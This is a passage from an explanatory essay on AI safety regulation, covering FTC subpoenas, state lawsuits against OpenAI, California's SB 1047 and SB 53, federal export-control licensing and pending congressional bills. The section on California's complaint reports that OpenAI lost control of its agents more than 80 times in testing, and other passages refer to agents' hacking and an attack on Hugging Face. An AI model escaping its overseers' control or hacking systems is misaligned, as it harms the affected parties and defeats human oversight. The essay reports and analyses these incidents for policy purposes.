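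Privacy promises gained legal force in this way years ago. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and the settlement became a binding order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A weakness of this approach is that the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so Facebook faced the large penalty only after a second breach.

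The FTC began investigating AI companies in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted records on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. With both, investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew, which was not possible with scorecards of voluntary commitments.

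On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, Curi wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Subpoenas gather evidence for a possible case, and a company can receive one without having broken the law.

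The investigation also has a political side. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the president's AI task force, and Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. If enforcement depends on an administration's priorities, regulators could punish one company for a broken promise and overlook another's. The subpoena to OpenAI is some evidence against selective enforcement in this case, since OpenAI has had better relations with the Pentagon than Anthropic has.

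State officials have gone further than the FTC and filed lawsuits. According to Action News Jax, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had concealed ChatGPT's risks. A group of state attorneys general sued in October over claims about the chatbot's safety for users, including children. California announced its own suit on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats OpenAI's public assurances as part of the offence. It alleges that the company repeatedly told users and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but did not follow its own internal policies. It states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Attorney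 General Rob Bonta's office accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

No court has yet tested these allegations. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53, though unfair-competition law can also cover conduct that violates another statute. If California wins, companies could face legal risk for what they write in their safety policies. That would lead some companies to follow their policies more carefully and others to promise less in them.

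### Do voluntary schemes delay laws?

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was much stricter than SB 53. It would have required developers to get outside audits and be able to shut down a dangerous model, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to stop it and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local.

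Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on more evidence, and he pointed to voluntary guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. This is fairly direct evidence that he treated voluntary federal work as one reason to do without a law, though he gave several others and might have vetoed the bill anyway. By the following summer, the Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

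SB 53 shrank too. The Assembly committee lists changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns", including these:

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue at which a developer counts as large | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
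| Some types of safety incident | Reportable without harm | Reportable only after harm |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. The table is good evidence that opposition weakened the law. It does not show that voluntary frameworks were the reason, because business groups also lobby against costs in industries that have no ethics principles.

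In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Joining either was voluntary, so a voluntary commitment made elsewhere would have replaced the duties in California's law. OpenAI argued that conflicting state rules would slow American companies down. A single standard would indeed be simpler, but the final law accepts federal standards only for reporting incidents, and only if they are as strict as California's.

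Companies and their investors also spend money on elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what it considers a patchwork of state AI laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a group that supports regulation.

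The federal government has tried to stop states from filling the gap. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a proposal to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The next month, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge such laws in court. In September 2026, he chose an accord with no penalties.

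Trump had rejected calls for regulation before the companies signed the accord, so the realistic alternative may have been no federal action at all. In that case, the accord added some duties without replacing a federal law. It could still make a binding law less likely if members of Congress who might have voted for one decide that the accord is enough. No vote has yet shown whether any of them think so.

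### The case against early laws

Laws are hard to change, and a rule that fits this year's models may be useless for the next ones. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Critics also argued that its fixed threshold would become obsolete as developers learned to train capable models more cheaply (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A law with a bad threshold can restrict harmless models while leaving dangerous ones unregulated.

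*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench a rule that does not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report supports SB 53 as a way out because the law makes companies disclose evidence that later rules can draw on. Its writers are not entirely detached, because one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the state working group whose recommendations shaped the law and has since joined Anthropic.

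SB 53 is an example of this dilemma. Less than a year after it took effect, its definition of an incident did not cover the most important AI incident California had seen. An opponent of early regulation could fairly say that lawmakers had imagined the wrong danger. But lawmakers had also narrowed the definition to satisfy opponents, so the gap can't be blamed only on acting early. A looser voluntary arrangement would have had the same gap unless the companies had chosen to fill it.

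Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigned for SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would at least have started work on mandatory audits. Both have an interest in showing the veto of SB 1047 was a mistake, and neither can know whether an auditor would have found the flaw in OpenAI's test environment. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

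A legislature can reduce the danger of locking in the wrong rule by planning to revise it. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that decide which models and companies SB 53 covers. But the department can only advise, and lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Every correction therefore needs another bill and another round of lobbying.

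Some developers now want more regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's leaders called for the law to be stronger, although they had opposed SB 1047. This could be a sincere change of mind, good business, or both, and either motive can produce a useful law. Supporting regulation can be good business because a company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the law requires its rivals to do the same.

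### What the government did in three weeks

The federal government can act much faster than any of these laws. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

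OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No legal order required this, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Compliance with a voluntary framework is weak evidence of self-regulation when the government has shown that it can block a release.

The export-control order was far more effective at changing what a developer does than SB 53 or any safety framework. It took working products off the market within days, whereas California needed more than a year after the veto to get a weaker law into force. But SB 53 sets out in advance what a company must do, and a court can review any penalty. The rules for the June framework are secret. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing arrangements. The government could use a power like this to stop a dangerous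 model or to punish a company that had angered the president, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI before it in early December 2026, none of them law. Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require:

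- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

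All three go further than SB 53, which lets the company decide whether to release a model. They would also give a clearer legal basis to the power that the Commerce Department used in June. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the draft with the strictest duties, would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would be working mainly under state laws, European rules and their own promises until the middle of 2028.
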